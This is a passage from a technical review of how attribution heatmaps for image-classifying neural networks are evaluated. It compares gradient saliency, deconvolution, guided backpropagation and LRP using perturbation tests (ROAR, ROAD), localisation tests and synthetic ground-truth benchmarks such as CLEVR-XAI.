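A lower accuracy means the heatmap was better at finding the pixels that carry information about the class. Hooker and colleagues did this for ImageNet and for datasets of bird and food photographs, with 18 ways of computing heatmaps, five fractions of removed pixels and five training runs each. They also included two pixel rankings that ignore the network, one random and one from a Sobel filter, which marks edges. The table gives some of the ImageNet accuracies in percent.

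| Ranking | 10% removed | 50% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.65 | 69.13 | 63.53 |
| Sobel edge filter | 72.89 | 71.61 | 65.94 |
| Gradient | 72.94 | 70.97 | 66.75 |
| Guided backpropagation | 72.29 | 71.18 | 70.38 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, from the gradient | 69.35 | 41.55 | 11.09 |

When 90% of the pixels were removed, choosing them at random destroyed more information than choosing them by the gradient or guided backpropagation. SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages the squared gradients of many noisy copies of the image, did far better than all three, as did VarGrad, which takes the variance of those gradients. Been Kim, one of the four researchers, also co-wrote the papers that introduced SmoothGrad and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues describe the plain methods as consistently worse than random at every share of pixels removed. Their figures show one small exception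 at 10%, where guided backpropagation did slightly better than random on all three data sets.

ROAR's plain gradient map did worse than a random ranking, but it ranked pixels by the signed derivative, so pixels with large negative derivatives came last. Gradient saliency normally uses the magnitude, as Samek and colleagues did in the 2015 comparison. Hooker and colleagues also tested squared maps, which rank pixels exactly as magnitudes do, and found that gradient saliency in this form did slightly better than random. Squaring helped guided backpropagation most, lowering accuracy by a further 8.43 points with 90% of pixels replaced.

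A more basic objection is that ROAR tests new networks, which can learn to use whatever information remains, rather than the network that the heatmap explains. Hooker and colleagues defend the procedure with an artificial data set of 16 features, only four of which carry information about the class. They ranked the other 12 as most important, the worst possible order. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it did not fall until informative features were removed. They conclude that retraining gives the correct answer.

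But all 16 features also contain the same random disturbance. A linear model can use the 12 uninformative features to estimate the disturbance and subtract it from the other four. If the fitted model did this, it depended heavily on those 12 features, and the fall in accuracy without retraining correctly reflected that dependence. ROAR correctly identifies which features carry information in the data, but a heatmap is supposed to show which features one particular network uses, and the two may differ.

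A related problem is that if the same evidence appears in several places, accuracy may not fall until every copy is removed. Hooker and colleagues therefore measure accuracy with different fractions of the pixels removed, and they expect a sharp drop when the last copy is removed.

### Hiding the gaps from the network

Retraining also lets the new network learn from the positions of the missing pixels, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) noted. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured how strong these cues are. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of the image. A good heatmap marks the object, so removing the marked pixels leaves a hole where the object was. A retrained network can get the answer from the hole's position, so accuracy stays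 high and the good heatmap gets a bad score.

To test whether this happens with photographs, the group at the University of Tübingen trained a network on CIFAR-10 using only black-and-white masks showing which pixels had been removed. With masks from one attribution method, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

Their remedy, ROAD (RemOve And Debias), makes the missing pixels hard to detect. It assumes that each missing pixel is a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each diagonal one. If the direct neighbours have the value 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the missing pixel gets 0.5. Where neighbours are missing too, ROAD solves the equations together. It then adds a little random noise to hide the regularity of the result.

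Rong and colleagues checked whether different versions of the test rank eight heatmap methods in the same order. They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Comparison between rankings | Fixed colour | ROAD's fill |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first against least relevant first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most relevant first against least relevant first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
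| With retraining against without, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With retraining against without, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

With a fixed fill colour, changing only the order in which pixels were removed produced unrelated rankings. One smoothed version of integrated gradients ranked worst when the most relevant pixels were removed first and best when the least relevant were. ROAD's fill removed much of this disagreement. It also made retraining almost unnecessary, which cut computing time to less than 1% of what retraining required.

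ROAD tested eight methods, all versions of integrated gradients or guided backpropagation, so its results do not cover gradient saliency, deconvolution or LRP. Plain guided backpropagation did badly in both orders of removal.

### The advantage of smooth maps

ROAR and ROAD share a bias towards blurry heatmaps. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, demonstrated it first with two random rankings of pixels in bird photographs, one that removed scattered pixels and one that removed a single rectangle. Neither ranking contained any information about a network, yet with half of each image gone, retrained networks reached 70.99% accuracy after the scattered removal and only 28.15% after the rectangle. A rectangle can hide a whole bird, while scattered gaps leave every part of it partly visible.

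They then blurred existing heatmaps, including gradient and gradient × input maps. Blurring uses only the map itself, so it cannot add information about the network. Even so, it improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the average ROAD score in 78 of 81. Many of the improvements were small and the comparisons overlap, but the overall trend is hard to dismiss. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* reports a similar effect for its own method, which matched the best methods under ROAR after its maps were smoothed.

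None of these studies tested LRP with ROAR. In such a test, LRP's maps might score better than the speckled gradient maps only because they are smoother. This is less of a problem in the 2015 test because it removed squares of 9 by 9 pixels for every method, although neighbouring squares can still merge into larger patches.

Without retraining, the bias may be reversed. Scattered damage leaves most of the information in place but lowers the score because the network was not trained on images damaged this way. Samek and colleagues blamed filter size for gradient saliency losing to deconvolution with large regions but not with single pixels. Gradient maps may also have scattered the single pixels more widely and so disturbed the network more. No experiment has separated the two explanations.

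### Removing the least relevant pixels first

A good ranking should also identify the least relevant pixels, so that removing them first keeps the class score high for as long as possible. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019), Tomsett and colleagues examined several kinds of reliability in perturbation measures, including the AOPC. For example, they checked whether a measure ranks the heatmap methods in the same order on different images, and whether measures of the same property agree. They found the measures unreliable for the model they tested. An edge detector, which does not use the network at all, had the best AOPC for removing the least relevant pixels first. They could not tell how much of the unreliability came from the measures and how much from the model or the heatmaps, so they advise against relying on any single measure.

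In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) compared integrated gradients with two of the methods from 2015, gradient saliency and LRP. They used both orders of removal and two fills. One fill copied pixels from a random training image, and the other used a diffusion model, which generated a plausible continuation of the surroundings.

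| Fill | Removed first | First place | Second place | Third place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training image | Most relevant | Integrated gradients | LRP | Gradient |
| Training image | Least relevant | LRP | Gradient | Integrated gradients |
| Diffusion model | Most relevant | LRP | Gradient | Integrated gradients |
| Diffusion model | Least relevant | Integrated gradients | LRP | Gradient |

Integrated gradients moved between first and last place, but LRP stayed ahead of the gradient in all four settings.

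To find out what drives such changes, Blücher and colleagues removed random patches and recorded how much probability the network still gave to the original class. A high value means that removing the patches had little effect on the prediction. The choice of fill affected this value most, with a typical spread of 0.188, followed by the number of patches (0.074), the network (0.055) and the shape of the patches (0.037). Training can also affect how much a given fill disrupts a network. Of two ResNet-50 networks, the one trained on heavily altered images still recognised objects confidently when plain patches covered much of the picture.

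To make rankings depend less on the fill, Blücher and colleagues propose the symmetric relevance gain, which is the average score when the least relevant pixels are removed first minus the average score when the most relevant are removed first. If a fill lowers both scores by the same amount, the subtraction cancels the effect. They report consistent rankings across 40 combinations of fill, patches and network.

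The subtraction does not help when the fill changes which pixels matter. On the three-pixel network with a black fill, the gradient has a gain of 1.5 and LRP-α1β0 has −0.25. With the average fill, the gradient has 0.5 and LRP-α1β0 has 1.5. This small example does not refute the consistency found on real networks, but it shows that such consistency is not guaranteed. Rankings can also be consistent but wrong, for instance if every version of the test is biased toward smooth maps.

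### How much of the 2015 ranking survives

The studies overlap very little in the methods they tested.

| Study | Gradient | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hooker and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Rong and colleagues | No | No | Yes | No |
| Song and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No |
| *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* | Yes | Yes | Yes | As excitation backprop |
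| Blücher and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Recent benchmarks have not closed the gap. Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) applied ten measures, including some for faithfulness, to LRP and four other methods on three sets of remote-sensing images, but none of the four was gradient saliency or deconvolution. The next section reports the 2026 pixel-flipping scores from *Playing the Network Backward* together with its localisation results.

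LRP's lead over gradient saliency has been the most consistent result. It appeared in the original work with noise at five region sizes, and again in a later study with two very different fills and both orders of removal. The later result is stronger evidence because integrated gradients ranged from first place to last across the same four settings. It is not fully independent, however, since Blücher and Vielhaben work at Berlin institutions that also employ developers of LRP.

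Deconvolution's second place is much less secure. It already depended on the size of the perturbed regions, and only one later study covered here tested deconvolution with more than one replacement value. That study's results were not intended as a ranking.

It remains unclear whether the gradient ranks pixels better than a random order, since the result varied with the data set in 2015 and with the use of signs under retraining. Guided backpropagation, which the 2015 comparison left out, has done worse, including under ROAR and ROAD. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* also found that retrained networks lost no accuracy on CIFAR-10 until 70% of the pixels that guided backpropagation ranked highest had been removed.

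## Whether the heatmaps fall on the object

Perturbation tests have to feed damaged images to the network. Localisation tests use the unaltered image, so they need no replacement value and no retraining. However, they compare the heatmap with an annotator's outline of the object rather than with the network's behaviour.

### What each test rewards

In the pointing game, a heatmap scores a hit if its single highest pixel lies on an object of the class in question. In *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) calculated the percentage of hits for each class and averaged it over the classes. The rest of the map doesn't count, so a map can score a hit even if it is noise everywhere except at that pixel.

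The relevance share is the sum of the scores inside the object's outline divided by the total. In *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019) counted only positive scores. A map that covers a whole dog evenly and a map that marks only its nose both get a share of 1. A uniform map gets a share equal to the fraction of the image that the object covers, so high shares are easier to get on large objects. Kohlbrenner and colleagues therefore also divided the share by that fraction. If 40% of the positive scores fall on an object that covers 10% of the image, the weighted share is 4, while a uniform map always gets 1. An object that fills half the image can get at most 2, so small objects have the most influence on the average.

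The score also depends on how the object is outlined. A box around a giraffe includes a good deal of sky, and a heatmap that marks this sky scores as well as one that marks the giraffe. A pixel mask avoids this because it follows the animal's contour and leaves out the sky.

Other tests keep only the heatmap's pixels above a threshold and measure how well they overlap the object. Aksoy (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, showed on 500 images of skin lesions that the choice of threshold can change which method scores higher. At a threshold of 0.3, a smoothed version of integrated gradients overlapped the lesions better than LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's responses to altered images (0.198 against 0.157). At 0.5, LIME scored higher (0.157 against 0.110). The study did not include any of the four methods compared here, but the problem affects any heatmap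 whose scores vary gradually.

The grid test tiles several photographs, only one of which shows the class being explained. The score is the share of positive relevance that falls in that tile, so a uniform map on a two-by-two grid scores 1/4. A method that marks every conspicuous object regardless of class scores poorly, even if its maps look tidy on single photographs.

### Correct maps that miss the object

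None of these scores depends on what the network computes. For the same three-pixel network and input $(2, 1, 0)$, one annotator might outline the first two pixels as the object while another outlines the third.

| Heatmap | Pixel scores | Object is pixels 1 and 2 | Object is pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0, 2, 1) | Hit, share 0.67 | Miss, share 0.33 |
| Deconvolution | (−1, 3, 5) | Miss, share 0.375 | Hit, share 0.625 |
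| Guided backpropagation | (1, 1, 1) | Tie, share 0.67 | Tie, share 0.33 |
| LRP-ε, ε near 0 | (0, 2, 0) | Hit, share 1 | Miss, share 0 |
| LRP-α1β0 | (4/3, 2/3, 0) | Hit, share 1 | Miss, share 0 |

Deconvolution moves from last place to first although neither the network nor any heatmap has changed. The LRP maps have either all of their relevance on the object or none of it, because LRP assigns no relevance to pixels with the value 0. In photographs, this could help LRP when the background is close to zero in the network's input and hurt it when the object is. If the network first subtracts the average colour, zero corresponds to that colour.

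In real images, correct maps fail this test mainly because networks use context. Zhang and colleagues show a heatmap for "sink" with its highest scores on the tap, and one for "skis" with its highest scores on the ski poles. They call these failures, since the attention "falsely focuses on the faucet". But taps and sinks usually appear together, so the network may well have used the tap, in which case the test rejects a correct heatmap. Another of their networks concentrated on the child when given the label "father" for a family photograph. This is useful evidence of what the network had learned, but it would count as a miss.

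Kohlbrenner and colleagues checked for this problem before running their test. They covered either the object or everything outside its box with average values from the training set and recorded how far the class score fell. Covering the object lowered the score more than covering the same area of background, especially when the object was small. Their two networks therefore relied mainly on the object, which justifies expecting a good map to put most, but not all, of its relevance there. If a network takes 80% of its evidence from the object, a map that puts 80% of its relevance there is better than one that puts 95% there, but the correct share for a given photograph is unknown.

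Where a heatmap falls also depends on the network. In their 2016 overview of LRP, Samek and colleagues compared two networks' LRP maps of one animal photograph and found that GoogLeNet's map was more concentrated on the animal's face than CaffeNet's. A difference in localisation may therefore come from the networks rather than the heatmap methods, so methods can be compared fairly only on the same network.

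The grid test reduces the problem because each photograph brings its own context into its tile. If a network recognises a sink by its tap, the tap is still in the sink's tile. However, the combined image is unlike anything in the training data.

### The pointing game on VOC and COCO

Zhang and colleagues compared gradient saliency, deconvolution and LRP directly, which few studies have done. They used 4,952 test images from PASCAL VOC 2007 with boxes around the objects and 40,137 validation images from MS COCO with pixel masks. They tested CNN-S (an improved AlexNet) and the deeper VGG16 and GoogLeNet. The table gives the percentage of hits on all images, then on difficult ones, where objects of the target class cover less than a quarter of the image and at least one other class is present.

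| Images and network | Centre of the image | Gradient | Deconvolution | LRP | Excitation backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, CNN-S | 69.5 / 42.6 | 78.6 / 59.8 | 73.1 / 45.9 | 68.1 / 41.3 | 73.7 / 52.9 |
| VOC, VGG16 | 69.5 / 42.6 | 76.0 / 56.8 | 75.5 / 52.8 | – | 76.9 / 55.1 |
| VOC, GoogLeNet | 69.5 / 42.6 | 79.3 / 61.4 | 74.3 / 49.4 | 72.8 / 50.2 | 79.3 / 60.4 |
| COCO, CNN-S | 27.7 / 19.4 | 38.7 / 30.1 | 36.4 / 28.4 | 32.5 / 24.0 | 35.0 / 27.7 |
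| COCO, VGG16 | 27.7 / 19.4 | 37.1 / 30.7 | 38.6 / 30.8 | – | 39.5 / 32.5 |
| COCO, GoogLeNet | 27.7 / 19.4 | 42.6 / 36.3 | 35.7 / 27.9 | 40.2 / 32.7 | 43.6 / 37.1 |

The centre column gives the score for pointing at the middle of every image without using a network. Photographers tend to put objects there, so this scores 69.5% on VOC. LRP scored slightly lower with CNN-S.

Among the three older methods, the gradient ranked first in five of the six rows, and deconvolution ranked first in the other, VGG16 on COCO. LRP ranked last in three of the four rows where it was tested. It was too slow for VGG16, where the COCO maps alone would have taken more than 950 hours. In the 2015 region-perturbation comparison, LRP had ranked first and the gradient last.

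Several details of the set-up make this reversal less conclusive. Zhang and colleagues used the LRP developers' own software but did not name the propagation rule, and the choice of rule matters a great deal. Excitation backprop, their name for the LRP-α1β0 rule, scored higher than the maps labelled LRP in every row that has both. However, they computed it at an intermediate layer, chosen for each network on held-out images, and computed the other maps at the pixel level. Their deconvolution was an improved version from a later paper, so its scores may not apply to the original rule. They also blurred the gradient, deconvolution and LRP maps, which helped all three slightly, and added a 15-pixel margin around every object.

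The choice of layer can explain much of such differences. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) compared methods at several layers and found that the gaps between some of them essentially disappear when they are computed at the same layer. Smoothing the maps afterwards also significantly improved localisation for some methods, by amounts that depended on the network.

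Two further experiments by Zhang and colleagues show how much the ranking depends on the test. In one, they drew a box around the high scores of each map, using a threshold tuned for each method, and counted an error if the box overlapped the true ImageNet box by less than half. The error rate was 38.7% for excitation backprop, 41.6% for both the gradient and deconvolution, and 57.8% for LRP. Contrastive excitation backprop, which subtracts the map for "not this class", had won the pointing game on every network and both data sets, but its error rate here was 57.0%. It tends to mark only the most distinctive part of an object, which suits the pointing game but not drawing a box around the whole object.

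The other experiment matched phrases from picture captions to regions of the image. It ranked candidate regions by the sum of the heatmap scores inside them, with a penalty for size. Here LRP matched or beat the gradient. The correct region was among the top five for 51.6% of phrases with LRP, 49.6% with the gradient and 48.4% with deconvolution. When the correct region was small, it ranked first for 11.8% of phrases with LRP, 7.6% with the gradient and 11.3% with deconvolution. LRP's weakness in the pointing game, where a single stray pixel can cause a miss, did not carry over to sums over regions, which one pixel changes very little.

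### LRP composites against single rules

Practitioners had settled on LRP composites by looking at the heatmaps, and nobody had measured the benefit until Kohlbrenner and colleagues used the relevance share to compare composites with a single rule applied to every layer. They ran CaffeNet on about 10,000 VOC images and VGG-16 on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with guided backpropagation for comparison.

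| Heatmap | VOC share | VOC weighted | ImageNet share | ImageNet weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite with α2β1 and a flat first layer | 0.532 | 2.716 | 0.714 | 1.902 |
| Composite with α1β0 | 0.539 | 2.664 | 0.690 | 1.704 |
| LRP-0 | 0.480 | 2.128 | 0.632 | 1.347 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.470 | 1.943 | 0.710 | 1.640 |
| LRP-α2β1 | 0.452 | 1.843 | 0.706 | 1.702 |
| LRP-α1β0 | 0.403 | 1.486 | 0.699 | 1.609 |
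| Uniform map | 0.322 | 1.000 | 0.547 | 1.000 |

On VOC, the composites clearly beat guided backpropagation and every rule used alone. On ImageNet, the best composite leads comfortably by weighted share, but by plain share it is only 0.004 ahead of guided backpropagation, which beats the other three composites tested. Most of the benefit on ImageNet thus comes from small objects. ImageNet objects are often large, and nearly any map falls on an object that fills most of the picture.

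LRP-0 ranked first among the single rules on CaffeNet and last on VGG-16. Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute the difference to depth, because LRP-0 behaves like gradient × input and gradients become noisier in deeper networks. LRP-αβ tends to mark every object in the picture, whatever its class. This lowers its score more on VOC than on ImageNet, because VOC photographs often contain several classes.

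Because LRP-0 is very close to gradient × input, this experiment partly fills a gap in the 2015 comparison. The composites beat LRP-0 on both networks, so their advantage must come from how they propagate relevance and not just from multiplying by the pixel values. However, the group includes several of LRP's developers, and the experiment did not test plain gradient saliency or deconvolution.

### The benchmark of 2026

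The most detailed recent comparison is in *Playing the Network Backward*. Its test set has 565 photographs from 50 classes of ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with pixel masks. Another 50 photographs, one per class, formed a validation split for choosing each method's settings. The paper comes from a university in Dublin and from Berlin institutions including the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute and the Technical University, where much of the work on LRP took place. It also proposes a new method adapted from LRP-α2β1.

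The mask share here uses absolute values, so strong negative relevance on the object counts as a success. If several pixels tie for the highest value, the pointing game counts a hit when any of them lies on the object. "Top 1,000" is the fraction of the 1,000 highest-valued pixels that lie on the object. These are the results for ResNet-50.

| Heatmap | Settings tried | Mask share | Pointing game | Top 1,000 |
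|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 0.481 | 0.556 | 0.568 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 0.549 | 0.789 | 0.738 |
| LRP-ε | 7 | 0.603 | 0.775 | 0.714 |
| LRP-γ | 30 | 0.711 | 0.842 | 0.822 |
| LRP-α2β1, fixed | 1 | 0.693 | 0.752 | 0.756 |

On VGG-16 the gaps are smaller and the order is different.

| Heatmap | Settings tried | Mask share | Pointing game | Top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 0.522 | 0.738 | 0.688 |
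| SmoothGrad | 3 | 0.533 | 0.782 | 0.723 |
| LRP-ε | 7 | 0.613 | 0.832 | 0.745 |
| LRP-γ | 30 | 0.601 | 0.692 | 0.704 |
| LRP-α2β1, fixed | 1 | 0.619 | 0.759 | 0.691 |

Comparing the tuned LRP rows with the plain gradient is not quite fair. The LRP-γ setting was chosen from 30 ways of dividing the relevance because it agreed best with the masks, while the gradient had only one setting. The LRP settings were chosen on separate images, which prevents luck on the test images from inflating the scores, but the search still favours maps that match the annotators' masks, whether or not they describe the network better.

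SmoothGrad is a fairer gradient-based comparison because its noise level can be tuned. Averaging over 50 noisy copies of each image raises the gradient's pointing score on ResNet-50 from 0.556 to 0.789, slightly above LRP-ε's 0.775, though the 95% confidence intervals overlap almost completely. LRP-ε still has the larger mask share, 0.603 against 0.549, and those intervals don't overlap. LRP-γ scores higher than SmoothGrad on all three measures on ResNet-50, although its setting was chosen from ten times as many options. On VGG-16, it scores higher only in mask share.

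The method in the fixed LRP-α2β1 row was not tuned on the validation images. It still beats the plain gradient on every localisation measure for both networks, so tuning cannot explain all of LRP's advantage. It puts more of its total score on the object than SmoothGrad does, but its highest-scoring pixel falls on the object less often. The 2016 phrase-matching experiment showed a similar pattern.

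Tuning on 50 images also led to a poor choice in one case. On VGG-16, the LRP-γ setting chosen for localisation scored 0.692 in the pointing game, below the untuned gradient. Another LRP-γ setting, chosen for its perturbation scores, reached 0.793 on the same test images and had a slightly larger mask share.

The benchmark's two tables for convolutional networks omit guided backpropagation and deconvolution, as well as the image-centre and uniform-map baselines. Because the centre alone did well on VOC, a pointing score of 0.738 is hard to judge without that baseline. KernelSHAP had the highest pointing score on ResNet-50, 0.965. It alters patches of the image and gives every pixel in a patch the same score, so under the tie rule only one pixel of its highest-scoring patch needs to touch the object.

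### Where localisation and pixel flipping disagree

The researchers also ran perturbation and noise tests on the same maps, where lower values are better. For pixel flipping, they replaced about 1% of the image at a time with its mean colour and measured the area under the class score over the first 5% and 20% of the steps. The patch test removes squares of 39 by 39 pixels instead. The last two columns give the largest and average change in the map when random noise is added to the image, relative to the size of the map.

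| Network and heatmap | Flipping, 5% | Flipping, 20% | Patches | Largest change | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, gradient | 6.33 | 5.91 | 5.03 | 1.45 | 1.07 |
| ResNet-50, SmoothGrad | 6.05 | 5.17 | 4.43 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| ResNet-50, LRP-ε | 5.94 | 5.14 | 4.32 | 1.25 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-50, LRP-γ | 5.69 | 4.53 | 3.94 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| VGG-16, gradient | 14.47 | 10.96 | 6.47 | 1.21 | 0.95 |
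| VGG-16, SmoothGrad | 14.12 | 9.24 | 5.77 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| VGG-16, LRP-ε | 12.63 | 8.61 | 5.69 | 1.17 | 0.92 |
| VGG-16, LRP-γ | 14.83 | 10.07 | 5.01 | 0.52 | 0.37 |

On ResNet-50, LRP-γ has the best score in every column, and LRP-ε scores only slightly better than SmoothGrad in pixel flipping. On VGG-16, LRP-ε does best when scattered pixels are removed and LRP-γ does best when whole patches are removed, which resembles the effect of region size in the 2015 comparison. LRP-ε is almost as sensitive to noise as the gradient is, as its similarity to gradient × input would suggest.

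A heatmap can match the object well and still do poorly in these tests. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse map from the last convolutional layers, reached a mask share of 0.664 and a pointing score of 0.873, both far above the gradient's. It did worse than the gradient in both pixel-flipping columns (6.42 and 6.15) but better when patches were removed.

*Playing the Network Backward* introduces a method with a setting that concentrates relevance on the strongest paths through the network. On a vision transformer, which is not a convolutional network, the version tuned for localisation had a mask share of 0.711, compared with 0.509 for plain LRP-α2β1, but its pixel-flipping area over the first 20% of steps was worse (7.48 compared with 6.97). The convolutional networks showed little of this trade-off, but the paper warns that sharper maps can drop evidence outside the mask that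 the network used.

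## Tests on data where the relevant pixels are known

Localisation tests on photographs cannot show how much of a network's evidence comes from the object. Researchers can get closer to an answer by making the images themselves. They choose which pixels carry information about the label, train a network on the images until it is highly accurate, and measure how much of each heatmap falls on those pixels. The test does not replace any pixels, so the network sees only the kind of image it was trained on.

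This approach assumes that the network uses the pixels its designer had in mind, which high accuracy does not guarantee. Suppose every image shows either a T in the top left corner or an L in the bottom right. A network can label all of them correctly by detecting only the T, because an image without a T must have an L. A correct heatmap for this network would leave the bottom right corner blank, and a test that requires high scores in both corners would wrongly penalise it.

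### One object among several

In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek reduce this risk by asking the network questions about computer-generated scenes from the CLEVR dataset. Each scene in their test shows three to ten objects of different shapes, sizes, colours and materials on a plain grey surface. A simple question might ask what the small cyan ball is made of, and the network chooses one of 28 possible answers. The question determines which object matters, so one picture can have different correct heatmaps for different questions.

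A small convolutional network processes the image, a second network processes the words of the question, and fully connected layers combine their outputs. The system correctly answered 98.2% of 39,761 simple questions, each about a single object, and 93.3% of 100,000 complex questions, which can involve several objects. Arras and colleagues compared the heatmaps only for questions the system answered correctly.

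They used two measures. Write $G$ for the set of pixels on the target object, $K$ for the number of pixels in it and $R_p$ for the heatmap's score at pixel $p$. Then

$$\text{mass accuracy} = \frac{\sum_{p \in G} R_p}{\sum_{p} R_p}, \qquad \text{rank accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of the } K \text{ highest-scoring pixels in } G}{K}.$$

Mass accuracy is the relevance share from the previous section, calculated with the object's exact outline. If the object covers 400 pixels and 300 of the 400 highest-scoring pixels lie on it, the rank accuracy is 0.75.

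The table gives average results for the simple questions. The last two columns show mass accuracy for targets larger than 1,000 pixels and mass accuracy when every object in the scene counts as correct.

| Heatmap | Mass | Rank | Mass, large targets | Mass, all objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, best version | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Excitation backprop (LRP-α1β0 in every layer) | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
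| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Gradient × input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Deconvolution | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.29 |

The average target covers 428 of the image's 16,384 pixels, so a uniform map would have a mass accuracy of about 0.03. Deconvolution did better but still put most of its scores on the empty background. LRP scored highest on both measures, and the order was almost the same for the complex questions. On those questions, with the strictest choice of target objects, LRP had a mass accuracy of 0.82, guided backpropagation 0.65, the gradient 0.45 and deconvolution 0.17.

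The gradient does much better on large targets. Its gap to LRP shrinks from 0.36 to 0.09, and it overtakes guided backpropagation. Much of its low average therefore comes from small or partly hidden objects.

Gradient × input does slightly worse than the gradient alone, possibly because the pixel values ran from 0 to 1. The grey background therefore had values above zero and could receive high scores. Arras and colleagues expect that centring the data would have brought the background close to zero and improved the result.

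### How tuning and squaring affect the scores

Samek is one of the developers of LRP. He and his co-authors tried several versions of each method on the benchmark questions and reported the best version's score on those same questions. It is safer to tune the methods on separate validation images before the final test, as *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) does.

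Tuning made a large difference. Deconvolution reached an accuracy of 0.18 when its rule applied only to the convolutional layers, but was near zero when the rule applied to every ReLU. The best version of LRP used α1β0 in the hidden layers and, at the pixels, the rule based on the lowest and highest possible values. LRP-ε in every layer did very poorly, which is consistent with the low score of gradient × input, a closely related method. Excitation backprop uses one rule throughout and still reached 0.80, so fine adjustments do not explain LRP's lead over the gradient. The choice between α1β0 and ε does matter, since LRP would not have shown this lead with ε.

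This order of the LRP rules reverses the one Binder and colleagues found with region perturbation, where ε = 1 came first and α1β0 last. The questions in CLEVR may explain the difference. In an ordinary classifier, LRP-α1β0 tends to mark every object in the picture, whatever its class. In the CLEVR network, the question influences the hidden layers and can reduce the activity caused by irrelevant objects, so a rule that doesn't distinguish between classes is less likely to mark the wrong objects.

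The mass scores also depend on how each pixel's three colour values are combined into one. LRP did best with the sum of their squares, which gives more weight to pixels with high scores. If a heatmap gives 3 to a grey pixel on the object and 1 to a grey pixel outside it, the object's share is 0.75 before squaring and 0.9 after. The best gradient version squared the derivatives first and then squared them again when combining the colours, which would raise the share to 0.99. LRP's mass accuracy of 0.85 therefore does not mean that 85% of the network's output came from the target. The rank accuracies are easier to interpret because squaring cannot change the order of positive scores.

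### Does the network use the target object?

Arras and colleagues tested their assumption with questions about colour, because the answers are visible only on the target object. LRP's mass accuracy rose slightly, from 0.85 to 0.87, while the gradient's stayed at 0.49. They concluded that the network relies mainly on the target for every type of question.

The argument is convincing for colour questions, since the network answers nearly all of them correctly and could not do so if it ignored the target. But the network may also need other objects to find the target. A question about "the large ball" requires it to rule out the smaller balls, so a heatmap that gives them some of the score is not necessarily wrong. For other types of question, the evidence that the network behaves the same way comes from the heatmaps that the benchmark is supposed to test. The outlines also leave out the objects'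 shadows, which could help the network recognise a shape.

The assumption that the network used the object in question may not hold when its answer is wrong. In one scene, the network answered "brown" to a question about a yellow ball. LRP put none of its score on the ball, and Arras and colleagues concluded that the network had used a small brown cylinder instead. In another, the network answered "blue" for a small purple block, apparently because it used a large blue cube. The gradient had a mass accuracy of 0.94 on the purple block, and LRP had 0.37. If the network did use the blue cube, LRP gave the better explanation despite its lower score. Arras and colleagues excluded wrong answers from the comparison for this reason.

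### Pixels that help without carrying information

The background in CLEVR is the same plain surface in every scene. In a photograph, the background can help a network even when it has no statistical association with the class by itself. For example, if the lighting brightens both an object and the wall behind it, the network can use the wall to correct for the lighting. A feature that helps in this way, by removing noise from features that are associated with the class, is called a suppressor.

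Two pixels are enough to show the problem. Let $y$ be 1 for a light object and −1 for a dark one, and let $n$ be the effect of the lighting, which is independent of the class. The first pixel shows the object and the second shows the wall, with brightness measured relative to an average picture:

$$x_1 = y + n, \qquad x_2 = n, \qquad f = x_1 - x_2 = y .$$

The network's output $f$ is always correct. The wall pixel alone does not show whether the object is light or dark, but without it the network could not separate the object from the lighting. The table shows the heatmaps for a light object, so $f = 1$ in both columns.

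| Heatmap | Bright room, $x = (4, 3)$ | Dim room, $x = (-2, -3)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, deconvolution, guided backpropagation | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| LRP-0 | (4, −3) | (−2, 3) |
| LRP-α2β1 | (2, −1) | (−1, 2) |
| LRP-α1β0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |

The gradient gives the two pixels equal weight. LRP-0 gives the wall pixel 43% of the total magnitude in the bright room and 60% in the dim one. LRP-α1β0 changes most, shifting all the relevance from the object in the bright room to the wall in the dim room. Its dim-room map could mislead a viewer into thinking that the wall reveals the class.

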